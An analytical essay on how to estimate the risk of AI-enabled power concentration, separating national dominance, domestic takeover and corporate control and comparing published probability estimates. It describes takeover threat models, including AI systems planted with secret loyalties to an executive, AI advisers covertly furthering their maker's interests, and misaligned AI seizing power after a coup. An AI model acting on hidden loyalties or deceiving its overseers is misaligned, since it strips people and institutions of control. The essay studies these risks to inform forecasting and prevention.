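# Estimating AI power concentration: separating national dominance, domestic takeover and corporate control

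## Three outcomes called "power concentration"

In discussions of artificial intelligence (AI), power concentration means a few people or institutions gaining control over many people's lives. Some researchers and grant-makers fear that advanced AI could concentrate power more than any earlier technology did, and a few of them have estimated the probability of that. The term covers at least three outcomes. One country could dominate the others, a few people could take over a state, or a company could acquire the powers of a state. Each outcome requires different conditions and harms different people, and any of them can happen without the other two.

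All three outcomes concern power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (2026), by Imogen Stead and Hamish Hobbs, adapts the sociologist Max Weber's definition and describes power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even against the resistance of others. This applies equally well to a general, a company or a country. By this definition, power is a matter of degree, and it is already unevenly distributed. Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, a profile for the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, reports that almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections. Yet no country earns more than a quarter of world income, and no company earns as much as 1%. *Extreme* power concentration would go well beyond this, with a small group of people gaining lasting, unchecked control over the lives of most others.

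**National dominance** is one country gaining lasting control over what other countries can do, by military or economic means. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites the precedent of Britain, whose early lead in the Industrial Revolution helped it build a global empire. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a lead large enough to allow complete world domination a "decisive strategic advantage". In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asks whether the leading AI country could achieve world domination through economic growth alone, without conquest. The dominant country's government gains, and probably many of its citizens do too. Foreigners lose their say over their own defence and trade, even if they still elect their own governments.

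**Domestic takeover** is a leader or small group gaining unchecked control of a state, by a coup or by dismantling the limits on their office. Ten soldiers were enough to carry out a coup in Ghana in 1981. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described an AI version in which a head of state has the AI systems in the government and army trained to obey him or her personally, then cancels an election some years later. The ruler gains at the expense of citizens and of the judges, legislators and rivals who used to stand in the way, while people abroad may notice little unless the country is a great power. If an existing autocracy only becomes much harder to remove, that is a related case called entrenchment, because nobody has seized new power.

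**Corporate control** means that a company or its leaders gain powers that normally belong to a state, either by seizing them or because the state comes to depend on the company. The East India Company, for example, was a trading firm that ended up ruling much of India with its own army. Executives and owners gain power, while voters and officials lose it, even if elections continue and officials keep their titles. The company's own government also loses power, whereas under national dominance it would gain power.

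National dominance can also lead to domestic takeover. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility of "snap coups" in a state that has just won an AI race, because whoever controls the winning system could subvert any political or military authority. Citizens who had gained from national dominance would then lose from the takeover.

### How three organisations define it

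Longview Philanthropy, a grant-maker, invited applications for work on the problem in its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* (2026). Its definition sits beside the other two like this:

| Source | Who gains power | What they gain | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 Hours | "a small number of people" | The power to make all the important decisions about the future | Not in the definition, though Hadshar expects reversal to be hard |
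| Longview Philanthropy | "a small group of people" | Control over the lives of everyone else | Durably |
| Stead and Hobbs | "a single actor or small group of actors" | Enough economic, political, military or epistemic power (control over what people know) to severely disempower a majority | Until nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it |

None of the three definitions specifies whether the actor is a government, a leader or a firm, and the examples given with them include all three. Hadshar writes of organisations that could be "either AI companies or governments". Stead and Hobbs describe "one country or lab" gaining a lead, and "a head of state or company leadership" replacing their officials with loyal AI. Longview wants to fund better policies at AI companies, oversight of governments' own use of AI, and more computing capacity in democracies so that no single country holds it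 all. Those priorities correspond quite closely to corporate control, domestic takeover and national dominance.

Using a single category is sensible for a grant round, and some authors also defend it on its merits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), for example, treats corporate and state concentration as distinct in pattern but similar in outcome. The single category becomes a problem when someone attaches a numerical estimate to it.

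A successful coup in one country would not automatically count as power concentration under Hadshar's definition, because no institution today makes all the important decisions, "not even the most powerful government in the world". But Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar herself, describes the seizure of a sovereign state as extreme concentration of power in its own right. The two thresholds were published within a year or so of each other and each is reasonable for its purpose, but the probability of meeting the lower one should be a good deal higher. Longview's "everyone else" and Stead and Hobbs's "majority" could in principle refer to one country's population. Both pieces go on to discuss global regimes or global disempowerment, though, so a coup in a moderately powerful country probably wouldn't meet their definitions either.

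National dominance fits the term just as awkwardly, because a democracy of several hundred million voters is not a small group. In Hadshar's account, one country outgrowing the world leaves a handful of people in charge only if the country was already very centralised or a power grab follows. Stead and Hobbs list "geopolitical hegemony" among the forms of disempowerment without that condition. Careful readers of this literature could therefore disagree about whether a dominant but still democratic country has concentrated power.

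Hadshar acknowledges in *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing her own piece, that people worry about different outcomes. Some worry mainly about the head of an AI company taking over the world, and others about a head of state doing so. Some are concerned only about rule by one person or a handful, others about unchecked rule by hundreds or thousands. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, uses a looser definition that combines power centralisation with the unfair distribution of benefits, so a respondent thinking about ordinary inequality and one thinking about a coup would be rating the same item.

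### One story, three dates

The profile contains an invented scenario that makes the difference concrete. Hadshar calls it very stylised, one of many ways things could go.

In 2029 a US company, Apex AI, builds a system that does AI research as well as human scientists can. This sets off an intelligence explosion, a period of rapid, self-reinforcing progress in which AI systems improve AI systems. Competitors, some of them in China, start their own within months. Fearing that China will use its industrial base to overtake the US, the US government puts all American AI development under a classified Oversight Council of officials and laboratory executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analytics and AI advisers. None of the three outcomes has happened yet. If anything, officials have gained power over companies, and the other six members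 can outvote Apex.

By 2032 AI companies generate most federal tax revenue, and the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and a rival, Paradox AI, that would give the combined firm 60% of the computing power used to train and run US AI systems. The council's economic models predict collapse and a Chinese victory if the merger is blocked, and the proposal fails. All the council's AI systems run on Apex's architecture, and they further Apex's interests in ways that weaker models cannot detect.

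Corporate control dates from this point because the state now relies on the company for advice on whether to restrain it, and has no independent way to check that advice. The lost merger battle would not be enough by itself, since companies already beat presidents in lobbying fights today.

By 2035 the US economy has tripled while other nations have stagnated, and the council's decisions determine which countries receive AI assistance. The US pulled ahead at some point in the preceding three years. Also in 2035, the Apex and Paradox executives are powerful enough to seize the council and dictate terms to other nations, but they don't, because their systems already steer every major decision in their favor.

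Whether that counts as a domestic takeover depends on the definition. The story has no tanks or cancelled election at any date, but a small group governs the country unchecked by 2035 at the latest, since the executives' AI systems draft most of the proposals, evaluate the options and control what the other council members see. I would want forecasters to choose a definition before giving a probability that depends on it.

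At the end of 2032, four well-informed observers would agree on every fact but disagree about whether power has become concentrated. An observer who means corporate control would say yes. One who means national dominance would say not yet, and one who means a coup would say no, and would still say no in 2035. An observer using Hadshar's own definition would probably also wait until 2035 to say yes.

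### Why AI bears on all three

One of the two main reasons researchers give for thinking that AI raises the chance of these outcomes is that it could replace human work, and with it the need for human cooperation. Even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, as Forethought points out, and any of these people can refuse. Large projects have needed many people to cooperate, such as the 130,000 employed by the Manhattan Project at its peak and the roughly 1.5 million it takes to run Amazon. A leader with an obedient AI workforce would not have to persuade anybody, and a chief executive with one would not have to worry about staff resigning or blowing the whistle. A government that got its revenue from AI companies instead of working taxpayers would have less reason to care what voters wanted.

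Replacing human labour with AI could also shift power between countries, through industry. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that once robots and AI can do nearly all skilled work, factories could build more factories without being limited by human labour. If authoritarian countries expanded faster, perhaps by saving more or ignoring environmental rules, democracies could lose power to them, possibly permanently.

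The other reason is that the first project to automate AI research could pull far ahead of its competitors. Its lead would favour its executives if the project is private, or whichever officials control access if a government has taken it over. In either case, the host country would have an advantage over every other country.

Neither mechanism is certain to operate. Hadshar allows that the intelligence explosion might fizzle, that commercial competition might put equally good AI in many hands, and that voters, the media and civil society will fight to keep the power they have. But doubts about the two mechanisms should not change all three estimates equally. *Extreme power concentration*, a LessWrong post that maps the field and has the same title as Hadshar's profile, argues that automation would shift power even in a world with several equally capable AI powers. If that is right, somebody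 who expects no runaway lead should cut their estimate of national dominance sharply but their estimate of domestic takeover by less, because a president with a loyal robot army could seize power at home without having the best robot army in the world.

### People in control, or AI in control

In all three outcomes, some people end up in control, whereas in an AI takeover, AI systems do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that AI can shift power among people without acting independently, including when it does just what its operators intend.

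Davidson, quoted in the LessWrong post, compares an AI takeover with an AI-enabled coup, a seizure of state power in which AI does work that once needed many human supporters. Each has three steps. In both, humanity first develops superhuman AI, and in the last step that AI seizes power. They differ only in the middle step. In a takeover, the AI is misaligned (it pursues goals its makers did not intend) and seeks power for itself, while in a coup, a small group controls the AI.

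The boundary between human and AI takeover is not clean. Forethought describes a plotter who uses AI systems without realising that they are misaligned; the coup succeeds for a while, and then the systems take power for themselves. A forecaster has to decide in advance whether to count this as a human takeover, an AI takeover or both, and if both, must avoid counting it twice in a total. Gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles, involves no seizure at all. It overlaps heavily with power concentration, but in its extreme form no human holds power, whereas under Hadshar's definition of power concentration some always do. Hadshar reports that some researchers think the distinction between human and AI takeover is not very meaningful and would call both power concentration. That view is defensible, but their estimates are not comparable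 with estimates that exclude AI takeover.

### What a probability has to state

Readers can hardly agree or disagree with a "10% risk of AI power concentration" unless the estimate specifies the event, place, actor, deadline and conditions.

The **event** needs the most careful definition, because small changes of wording can move a forecast by decades. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but put the same chance of full automation of all human occupations at 2116. Forecasts for "gains control of the state" and "becomes able to overrule the state" could easily differ by as much. In the Apex story, a company becomes able to overrule the state without formally taking control of it.

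**Place** matters because coups are almost unknown in mature democracies but do happen elsewhere, so a probability for "some country" will be much higher than one for the United States. The **actor** matters because someone who fears presidents and someone who fears chief executives can give the same probability that "a small group" will take power while expecting very different outcomes.

A **deadline** has to attach to the outcome itself. Longview thinks it plausible that hard-to-reverse steps towards extreme concentration could occur within five years, which is a claim about steps, and leaves the date of arrival open. A date also can't rescue a vague event. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, surveyed about 350 experts, and CFR reports that 75% expect nonstate actors to gain leverage over the state by 2035. A good lobbyist has leverage over the state now. (Nor is 75% a probability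 here; it is the share of respondents who expect the thing to happen.)

Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus have come much closer to a complete statement on a related matter. When Hadshar wrote her profile, they gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon, with no human in the loop, by 2030. The forecast specifies the event, place, actor and deadline, and it isn't conditional on anything else.

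Forecasts of power concentration usually depend on other assumptions, so they should state their **conditions** too. The dangers described in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in 2025, all depend on AI far more capable than that year's systems. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to such AI arriving by the deadline, and a 10% chance to a coup if it does arrive. The 10% is a conditional probability, the chance of one event given another, and the overall chance of a coup by this route is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. A forecaster could honestly give either number when asked "how likely is an AI-enabled coup?", even though they differ by a factor of two.

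Estimates also depend on which countermeasures the forecaster assumes, and forecasters often leave this unstated. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar call the risk significant "absent intervention" and think that work begun now could reduce it to very low levels. Two people with identical views of the danger may therefore give different estimates, one high because they assume nobody acts and the other low because they expect governments and companies to respond.

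## What published estimates count

Few people have put a number on any of the three outcomes. Tom Davidson came closest to a complete statement in August 2025, in *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an episode of the podcast AXRP. Daniel Filan asked him how high he thought the risk of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was. Davidson said he would say 10% if he had to pluck a number, "but it's very made up", and that his probability for an AI takeover was roughly the same.

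Anyone who repeats the 10% should also include the caveat "very made up". Davidson had co-written Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups a few months earlier, so his guess is better informed than most, but he made it on the spot in a conversation. It specifies a place and, fairly clearly, an event, but no deadline. The actor and the conditions become clear only from his explanation.

### How Davidson reached 10%

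Filan asked why the number was 10% rather than higher or lower. Davidson began with what he considers fairly likely. A very small number of companies will probably develop superintelligent AI. The government could gain a lot of control over how those companies use it, and if it doesn't try, power will stay concentrated inside firms whose chief executives face few effective checks. He also thinks chief executives will probably want somewhat more power. He cited Elon Musk, who he said was altering the prompts of the chatbot Grok so that it promoted political views Musk likes.

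Davidson then considered the steps that might well not happen. A company executive would have to decide to do something egregious, such as giving an AI system a secret loyalty, meaning a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. The executive might be unwilling to go that far, or the world might have introduced checks by then. The plan would also have to work technically, with the secret loyalty spreading into military systems and the plotter confident that the AI wasn't secretly pursuing goals of its own. Davidson said he wouldn't put steps like these above 50%, and suggested 40% each, which he thought came out at about 10%.

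He didn't do this multiplication or any of the calculations below. Two steps of 40% give 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, provided the second 40% already assumes the first step has happened. The gap between 16% and 10% may be loose rounding, but the "fairly likely" steps could also explain it, because three of them at 85% each would bring 16% down to just under 10%. Small changes to the two doubtful steps matter more. At 50% each they give 25%, and at 30% each they give 9%. I doubt many people can tell a 30% hunch from a 50% one on a question like this.

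A bigger difficulty is that both doubtful steps are steps in a coup by a company. Filan had asked about a coup in the United States by any route, and they had also discussed executive coups, in which a head of state removes the checks on his or her own office. Davidson noticed this as he finished, and said that maybe the number should be higher, since there is a company route and an executive route and "maybe you actually just want to add those up".

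Davidson gave no separate figure for the executive route. If it is also 16% and the two routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.84 × 0.84, or about 29%. Starting from 10% for each route gives 19%. The routes aren't really independent, since both become more likely if superintelligent AI arrives, and that lowers the combined figure a little. However, 16% may be too low for the executive route, since Davidson thinks mature democracies are pretty robust to military coups but have recently looked much less robust to executive ones.

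A reader who takes the 10% as Davidson's estimate that a president will use AI to seize control would be relying on a number he derived mostly from the behaviour of chief executives. He worked through a case of corporate control first and then remembered domestic takeover.

### The conditions behind the 10%

Davidson's estimate allows for the possibility that AI won't obey its operators, because he counts secret misalignment among the things that could make the plot fail. It also allows for society's response, because one of his reasons for doubting the first step was that the world might have recognized the danger in time. The warning in *AI-Enabled Coups*, by contrast, describes the risk if nobody intervenes.

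The point at which backsliding becomes a coup is also unclear. Davidson's best example of an executive coup is Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy in the mid-twentieth century that was widely considered authoritarian by 2020, but he admits that it's hard to say when the coup took place. He also cites Hungary, where the government has gradually removed checks and balances, as a case of backsliding. A forecaster who would count a similar decline in the United States should give a higher probability than one who would count only the removal of every check.

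In *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, a 2026 interview with Selcuk Gultasli for the European Center for Populism Studies, Davidson put the chance of an intelligence explosion within five years at around 50%. Multiplying this by his 10% estimate would not give a 5% chance of a US coup by 2031. The 10% has no deadline, and it already includes the arrival of superintelligent AI as one of the fairly likely steps, so multiplying would count the same doubt twice. The multiplication would be right only if Davidson had meant 10% *given* an intelligence explosion in that period, and his explanation doesn't read that way.

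For other countries, he used words instead of numbers. He thinks China and Russia are at "very large risk" of an executive coup "in the fullness of time", because their leaders start from a strong position. He adds that in China this might only cement the existing system, which would be entrenchment rather than a new takeover. A forecast for "some country" that counted those cases would have to be well above 10%.

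### A larger number for a looser event

One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of the paper *Gradual Disempowerment* puts the probability of "something in the ballpark of gradual disempowerment / extreme power concentration and loss of democracy" much higher, at "40%-ish".

It's hard to say what would make this forecast come true. The slash seems to mean "or", and "loss of democracy" could be a further requirement or just a description of the other two. The figure also covers two opposite outcomes, one where a few people hold power and one where nobody does. "In the ballpark" makes the forecast even looser. The commenter names no country, actor or date.

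It is also unclear whether the 40% is conditional. The comment replies to a reader who thought complete disempowerment unlikely if AI systems rarely lie or tamper, they don't gain strong rights before people have fully aligned them, and no global war breaks out. The commenter disputes how secure these assumptions are, then gives the 40% "at the end of the day". That sounds like an overall probability, but the comment can also be read as taking the three assumptions for granted.

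*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the same paper, guesses that scenarios in which all humans lose power even though technical alignment is solved are "10X less likely" than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. If the 40% covered only power concentration and the disempowerment of everybody, that ratio would put them at about 36 and 4 percentage points. The commenter might not accept this split, having argued that complete disempowerment deserves more consideration.

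The case for the lopsided ratio is that only dozens of people run the leading AI companies and the dominant countries. If alignment is solved, they can have truthful, superintelligent advisers who warn them when they are about to lose control, and they are few enough to coordinate. Ordinary people could still lose out badly without anyone plotting it. Their wages would disappear and states would have less reason to look after them, while a small minority kept collecting income from capital. The notes call this a route to power concentration too, though a less extreme one than a coup.

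Davidson's 10%, by contrast, requires somebody to attempt a coup. If the commenter had this slow route in mind, much of the 40% may cover outcomes Davidson was never asked about. One of the paper's authors, replying in the same discussion, could imagine serious disempowerment without any of the three assumptions failing completely, and expected the one about AI rights to fail first. Someone who agrees would attribute even less of the 40% to power concentration.

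### The figures in one table

Two more numbers are worth including because readers could easily mistake them for estimates of power concentration.

David Duvenaud, a University of Toronto computer scientist who once led a team at Anthropic, puts the probability of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, according to Robert Wilbin's summary of an interview recorded on 21 August 2025. The summary defines doom as the destruction of much of what humanity values, so both a lasting dictatorship and extinction might count. The figure comes right after a sentence on Duvenaud's thesis that people could lose control of the future even if alignment is solved, so readers might mistake it for the probability of that thesis alone.

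The other number, from the LessWrong discussion, is a conditional probability. One participant, who admits to not being an expert on Chinese politics, puts the chance of concentrated power "close to 1" if China wins the AI race and thinks it is lower if the United States wins. Another replies that how a country with a decisive strategic advantage treats the rest of the world depends more on the advantage and the country's needs than on which country it is. They seem to be discussing different outcomes, since the point about one-party rule concerns who governs the winning country and the reply concerns how that country treats everyone else.

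| Source | Figure | Event | Place | Actor | Deadline | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, to Filan | 10%, "very made up" | AI-enabled coup | United States | Company leaders in the derivation; perhaps also a head of state | None | None; allows for misaligned AI and for countermeasures |
| Davidson, to Filan | Roughly the same | AI takeover | Not stated | AI systems | None | None stated |
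| Commenter on *Gradual Disempowerment* | About 40% | Gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration, loss of democracy | Not stated | Not stated | None | Unclear |
| Same commenter | 10% | Direct takeover by scheming AI | Not stated | AI systems | None | After mitigations |
| Another participant in the discussion | "Close to 1" | Concentrated power | Not stated | Not stated | None | China wins the AI race |
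| *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* | A tenth as likely as extreme power concentration | All humans disempowered | World | Nobody in particular | None | Alignment solved |
| Duvenaud, to Wilbin | 70–80% | Destruction of much of what humanity values | World | Any | 2100 | None stated |
| Davidson, to Gultasli | About 50% | Intelligence explosion | Not stated | Not applicable | Five years from 2026 | None stated |

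### Which figures can be compared

The 10% and 40% estimates are compatible. A successful AI-enabled coup in the United States would almost certainly count as loss of democracy and probably as something "in the ballpark" of extreme power concentration. Davidson's event is therefore more or less a subset of the commenter's, so one person could consistently give Davidson's event 10% and the commenter's broader one 40%.

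Comparisons within one person's answers are safer, because someone who is generally gloomy will be gloomy about both items. Davidson rates a US coup and an AI takeover as equally likely. The commenter rates the disempowerment and concentration bundle as four times as likely as direct AI takeover, which gets 10% after mitigations such as control (measures meant to keep an AI system from causing harm even if it tries to). The plainer reading is that this 10% is the overall chance of takeover, but if it applies only to worlds where AI schemes, which the commenter gives a 20% chance, the overall chance would be 2%.

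On that reading, the two of them roughly agree about AI takeover, which is the best available point of comparison between them. If so, the gap between 10% and 40% probably comes more from the different events being estimated, especially the slow routes and other countries that the 40% includes, than from one of them being more optimistic. This is weak evidence, since neither figure has a deadline and Davidson didn't say which mitigations he was assuming, but it's better than comparing the headline numbers directly.

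The "close to 1" estimate is conditional on China winning, so it can't be compared with any of the others without an estimate of the chance that China wins. A reader who thinks that chance is 20% would get about 20 percentage points from this branch, and would still need an estimate for every other way the race could end. Estimates that assume alignment are conditional in the same way. The LessWrong post mapping the field, for instance, assumes that AI reliably does what its operators want, so a figure built on it would leave out every world where AI doesn't.

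Duvenaud's figure is the only one in the table with a calendar date. It is also the hardest to use, because the event it covers could result from any of the three outcomes or from none of them.

### What nobody has estimated

None of these numbers is for national dominance. The closest estimate is a conditional judgement from Davidson, not a number. He told Filan that if there is no coup in the United States, he thinks the country is unlikely to end up completely dominating the rest of the world. His reasons were that many of its powerful groups are committed to democracy and trade, and that competition between American companies would hold down the price foreigners pay for AI, whereas a dictator could force those companies to charge extortionate rates. By 2026 he was warning Gultasli that the United States might come to have near-unilateral control over the most important technologies. He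 hadn't necessarily changed his mind, since a country can control a vital resource without using it to dominate everybody completely. Gultasli also quoted Davidson's suggestion that the United States might eventually generate "99% of world GDP", which is a share of output in one scenario, not a probability.

None of the estimates here gives a separate figure for corporate control either. Davidson's 10% includes the chance that a company seizes power, but not the chance that a state comes to depend on one.

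Longview Philanthropy wrote in its 2026 request for proposals, "We lack detailed forecasts of how power concentration could unfold." It bases its case for urgency on capability trends, the possibility of automating AI research, and broader uncertainty. None of its twelve priority areas is specifically about forecasting, although it invited work on threat modelling and on tracking how governments use AI in critical functions. In *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar calls her profile an interim overview and lists what she wishes the field understood better, including the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", the tendency of states to neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need.

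## Whether to make one estimate or three

The published figures include no separate number for national dominance or corporate control, so an estimator who wants one has to produce it from scratch. Three careful estimates take more work than one and rest on weaker evidence. There is also a serious argument that the three outcomes are one process that can end with different people in charge, which would make the extra work misguided.

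### The case for a single estimate

Hadshar's 80,000 Hours profile describes three dynamics that could concentrate power: power grabs, economic forces that make some actors rich enough to influence or bypass institutions, and "epistemic interference", meaning the erosion of most people's ability to understand what is happening and act together. One of these might conceivably be enough, but she worries most about the combination. A group that has seized a government or a leading company can more easily amass wealth and control information. Wealth buys political influence, which makes another power grab easier, and a confused public would struggle to stop any of this.

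If that is right, sorting scenarios by who ends up in power may mean guessing the least predictable part. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines a mixture of AI companies, chip suppliers and governments becoming far more capable than everybody else. They compete by turning public opinion against their rivals and making strategic deals, and their number shrinks. Inside the organisations that remain, AI systems loyal to the people at the top replace the staff. The group left in power could be a cabinet or a board of directors, and nothing early in the scenario determines which.

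She expects AI to strengthen the link between money and power. Today, a billionaire who wants more work done has to find willing people with the right skills, organisations become inefficient beyond a certain size, and the number of humans can't be increased quickly. But someone with enough money and computing power could copy AI workers almost instantly and set millions of them to gathering information, so wealth would also buy a better understanding of events than other people have.

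Part of this loop already exists without advanced AI. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argued in 2017 that a firm dominating its market has the money and good reason to seek political influence, which then strengthens its hold on the market. *Gradual Disempowerment* applies similar reasoning to AI companies, which could use their growing wealth to win policies and public support for replacing workers, and so become wealthier still.

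The sociologist Michael Mann's theory of power generalises the argument. Mann distinguishes four sources of social power: ideological, economic, military and political. People can convert one into another, as when a donor finances a politician or a general with loyal troops becomes president. On this view, "corporate control" and "domestic takeover" mostly describe which kind of power someone started with, because anyone with extreme power will have acquired all four kinds by the end. But conversion is difficult. Few generals become very rich, and most billionaires could not command a regiment, which is a large part of why the three outcomes look so separate now. Hadshar's point about buying AI labour is a reason to expect these barriers to fall, at least for people who start with money.

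Nora Ammann of the British research agency ARIA, who has debated the subject with Hadshar on Forethought's podcast, looks for a common cause. Hadshar summarises Ammann's view in *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, research notes from September 2025, but warns that Ammann would probably put it differently. On this account, the most important general factor is that AI undermines the checks and balances that limit power today. Some checks are formal, such as laws and elections. Others exist because money, weapons and the ability to earn a living are spread widely enough for powerful actors to restrain each other. Soft checks exist because people can get information and the truth often persuades better than lies. All of these work imperfectly against actors with human abilities, and many might fail against a vastly faster and more capable actor.

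Hadshar finds it obvious that eroding one check makes the others easier to erode. She would worry much more about courts and elections in a country where a few people already controlled armed force and information. An estimator who accepts this could reasonably make a single estimate of whether the checks will hold, and treat who takes power as a detail.

Some historical evidence also points to a shared weakness. *Epistemic interventions are a promising way to reduce power*, which its author describes as a half-hour note, reports that control of information has played a significant role in both coups and democratic backsliding. If people understood their own interests, a would-be autocrat would struggle to win a referendum or a legislative majority, unless most people would in fact gain. The note acknowledges that a powerful enough executive could ignore public opinion and present the change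 as already done. An informed public is therefore a defence against several routes to power, but not all.

### The case for separate estimates

Hadshar writes in her notes that she prefers "more granular categories" and doesn't love "collapsing everything into one container". That container included AI takeover as well as human rule, so she is not endorsing a division of human rule by actor. But her view does show that someone can think the dynamics reinforce each other and still want to keep them in separate categories.

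Matthew Barnett's complaint is that people talk about AI being concentrated without saying what is concentrated. His post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* responds to Richard Ngo, who had proposed describing the rise of advanced AI on a spectrum from "concentrated" (one organisation in one country) to "distributed" (many organisations and countries). Barnett thinks those terms are too ambiguous and separates three things:

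- Development is concentrated if a few companies or governments build most of the leading models. Shares of computing power, revenue or research breakthroughs can measure this.
- Service provision is concentrated if a few firms run the models that everybody uses. A handful of developers could instead license their models to many independent hosts.
- Control is concentrated if a few people decide what AI systems do. In Barnett's extreme case every relevant system obeys the US president, and at the other extreme billions of users each direct their own.

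Control is closer than development or provision to power as Weber defined it. When Barnett wrote, he saw clear signs that development was becoming concentrated and moderately strong evidence that provision was consolidating, but he thought control was still fairly diffuse. AI could therefore be accurately described as highly concentrated or highly decentralised, depending on which of the three is meant. Turning a market-share figure directly into a probability of extreme power concentration confuses development with control.

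The three can vary independently, as Barnett says, but concentrated development could become concentrated control without users noticing. If billions of people directed their own AI assistants, but a company had secretly made all the assistants loyal to itself, control would look diffuse until the company used that loyalty. Biased advice could have a weaker version of the same effect, and Hadshar notes that the bias might arise just because nobody thought about how training would skew a model. Evidence that users are in charge therefore depends on evidence that the systems do what users ask.

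Estimates of concentration also depend on which layer of the AI supply chain they cover. *Artificial Intelligence* measures concentration across the supply chain with the same index for each layer, and finds that it rises from the models towards the inputs they depend on. A forecaster who looks only at competition between chatbots could miss the more concentrated part of the industry.

Official documents and expert surveys often merge different kinds of power concentration. The *Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, has a passage headed "Power Concentration". It warns that a small number of "corporations and countries" control most of the computing infrastructure, talent and data needed for the most advanced AI, then says that governments often have less power than people think because corporations are so influential. The same passage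 therefore places countries among the holders of power and governments among those losing it. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the comments under a single risk heading cover people delegating their decisions to tools owned by the top two AI companies, the global south falling behind the global north, and the ten largest companies' share of the S&P 500 stock index. The first is close to corporate control, the second is closer to national dominance, and the third might be neither.

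### Dividing by intention instead of by actor

Hadshar's notes include a two-by-two diagram that divides the subject differently. One axis is who holds the concentrated power, from AIs to humans. The other is how power becomes concentrated, from power-seeking, where somebody consciously tries to concentrate it, to "emergent" dynamics, where nobody plans it but the system as a whole produces it. She treats both axes as spectra, expects most scenarios to mix the two ends, and doesn't think either end of either axis is obviously better.

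The second axis concerns whether anyone is trying to bring the result about, which is easy to confuse with how fast it happens. In Hadshar's example of extreme power-seeking, a cabal of politicians has a Machiavellian ten-year plan to turn their country into a dictatorship and then seize power over the rest of the world. Her emergent example could take only a few months. Superhuman persuasion arrives before any defence against it, and competing firms fail to agree not to release it. One commenter objected that every system that survives seeks power, so the axis has no real emergent end. Hadshar admitted that her term was woolly, but her two examples still differ in intent.

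The diagram does not divide outcomes by actor. National dominance, domestic takeover and corporate control all involve human rulers, so they fall on the same side of the first axis, and each can occur with or without a plan.

| Outcome | Somebody plans it | Nobody plans it |
|---|---|---|
| National dominance | A government uses its lead in AI to dictate terms to other countries | One economy grows so much faster that the others come to depend on it |
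| Domestic takeover | A head of state has military AI trained to obey him or her personally | Events move so fast that legislators and voters can no longer check the executive |
| Corporate control | A chief executive plants secret loyalties in systems the government buys | Officials come to rely on a firm's AI, which favours the firm because of careless training |

An unplanned domestic takeover does not clearly fit the definition used here, which requires a coup or the dismantling of limits on an office. A forecaster should decide in advance whether to count an executive who ends up unchecked by accident.

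The diagram isn't Hadshar's preferred frame either. She wants finer categories, and she points out that AI takeover or gradual disempowerment might shift power to many non-human actors instead of concentrating it. She has no firm view on how likely each outcome is. Someone estimating only the three human outcomes can leave that question aside.

### Where each approach works

A single category works for judging how bad the end state would be. Hadshar's main worries about that state are atrocities that nobody can prevent, a future shaped by a narrow set of values, and a population with no labour to withhold and no force that could threaten its rulers. These worries apply whether the rulers were once ministers or executives, although the harms along the way differ.

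The argument from a shared end state is weaker than it first appears, because it depends largely on how the end state is defined. If a few people make all the important decisions, the result will look much the same however it came about. Most forecasts with a deadline concern an earlier stage. A dictator in a medium-sized country still faces foreign rivals, and according to Hadshar's profile, external threats to a regime disappear only when a single global hegemon remains.

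Turning one kind of power into another also takes time, and somebody can interrupt the process. A company that overrules regulators in 2032 may not be able to dictate terms to foreign governments until 2035, as in the Apex story. A forecast with a 2033 deadline would then include the first event but not the second.

The single category fails most clearly when a remedy makes one outcome less likely and another more likely. The profile gives the example of more government oversight of AI companies, which might make a company power grab harder but one by government officials easier. Suppose, with invented figures, that each has a 10% chance and that they cannot both happen. If new oversight powers cut the company's chance to 5% and raised the officials' chance to 15%, the combined estimate would still be 20%, and anyone who looked only at that number would conclude that the new powers had no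 effect.

The causes can also differ. News that foreign laboratories had caught up with the American leaders should lower an estimate of American dominance, but it is little evidence about whether a president could make the army's AI personally loyal. Hadshar and Davidson also disagree about causes. She says he takes economic and epistemic factors seriously but gives them less weight than she does and gives power grabs more. If both estimated 15% for "power concentration", readers could not see the disagreement or look for evidence that might resolve it.

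Ammann's argument is still useful for making separate estimates, because it identifies an input they share. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that AI badly weakens a country's checks and balances by some date. The forecaster gives a domestic takeover a 20% chance if that happens and a 1% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a domestic takeover is then 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.01, or 8.6%. If new evidence raises the 40% to 60%, the overall chance rises to 12.4%. An estimate of corporate control that uses the same input would rise too. A forecaster who had guessed the two figures separately might update one and forget the other.

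### A rule for choosing

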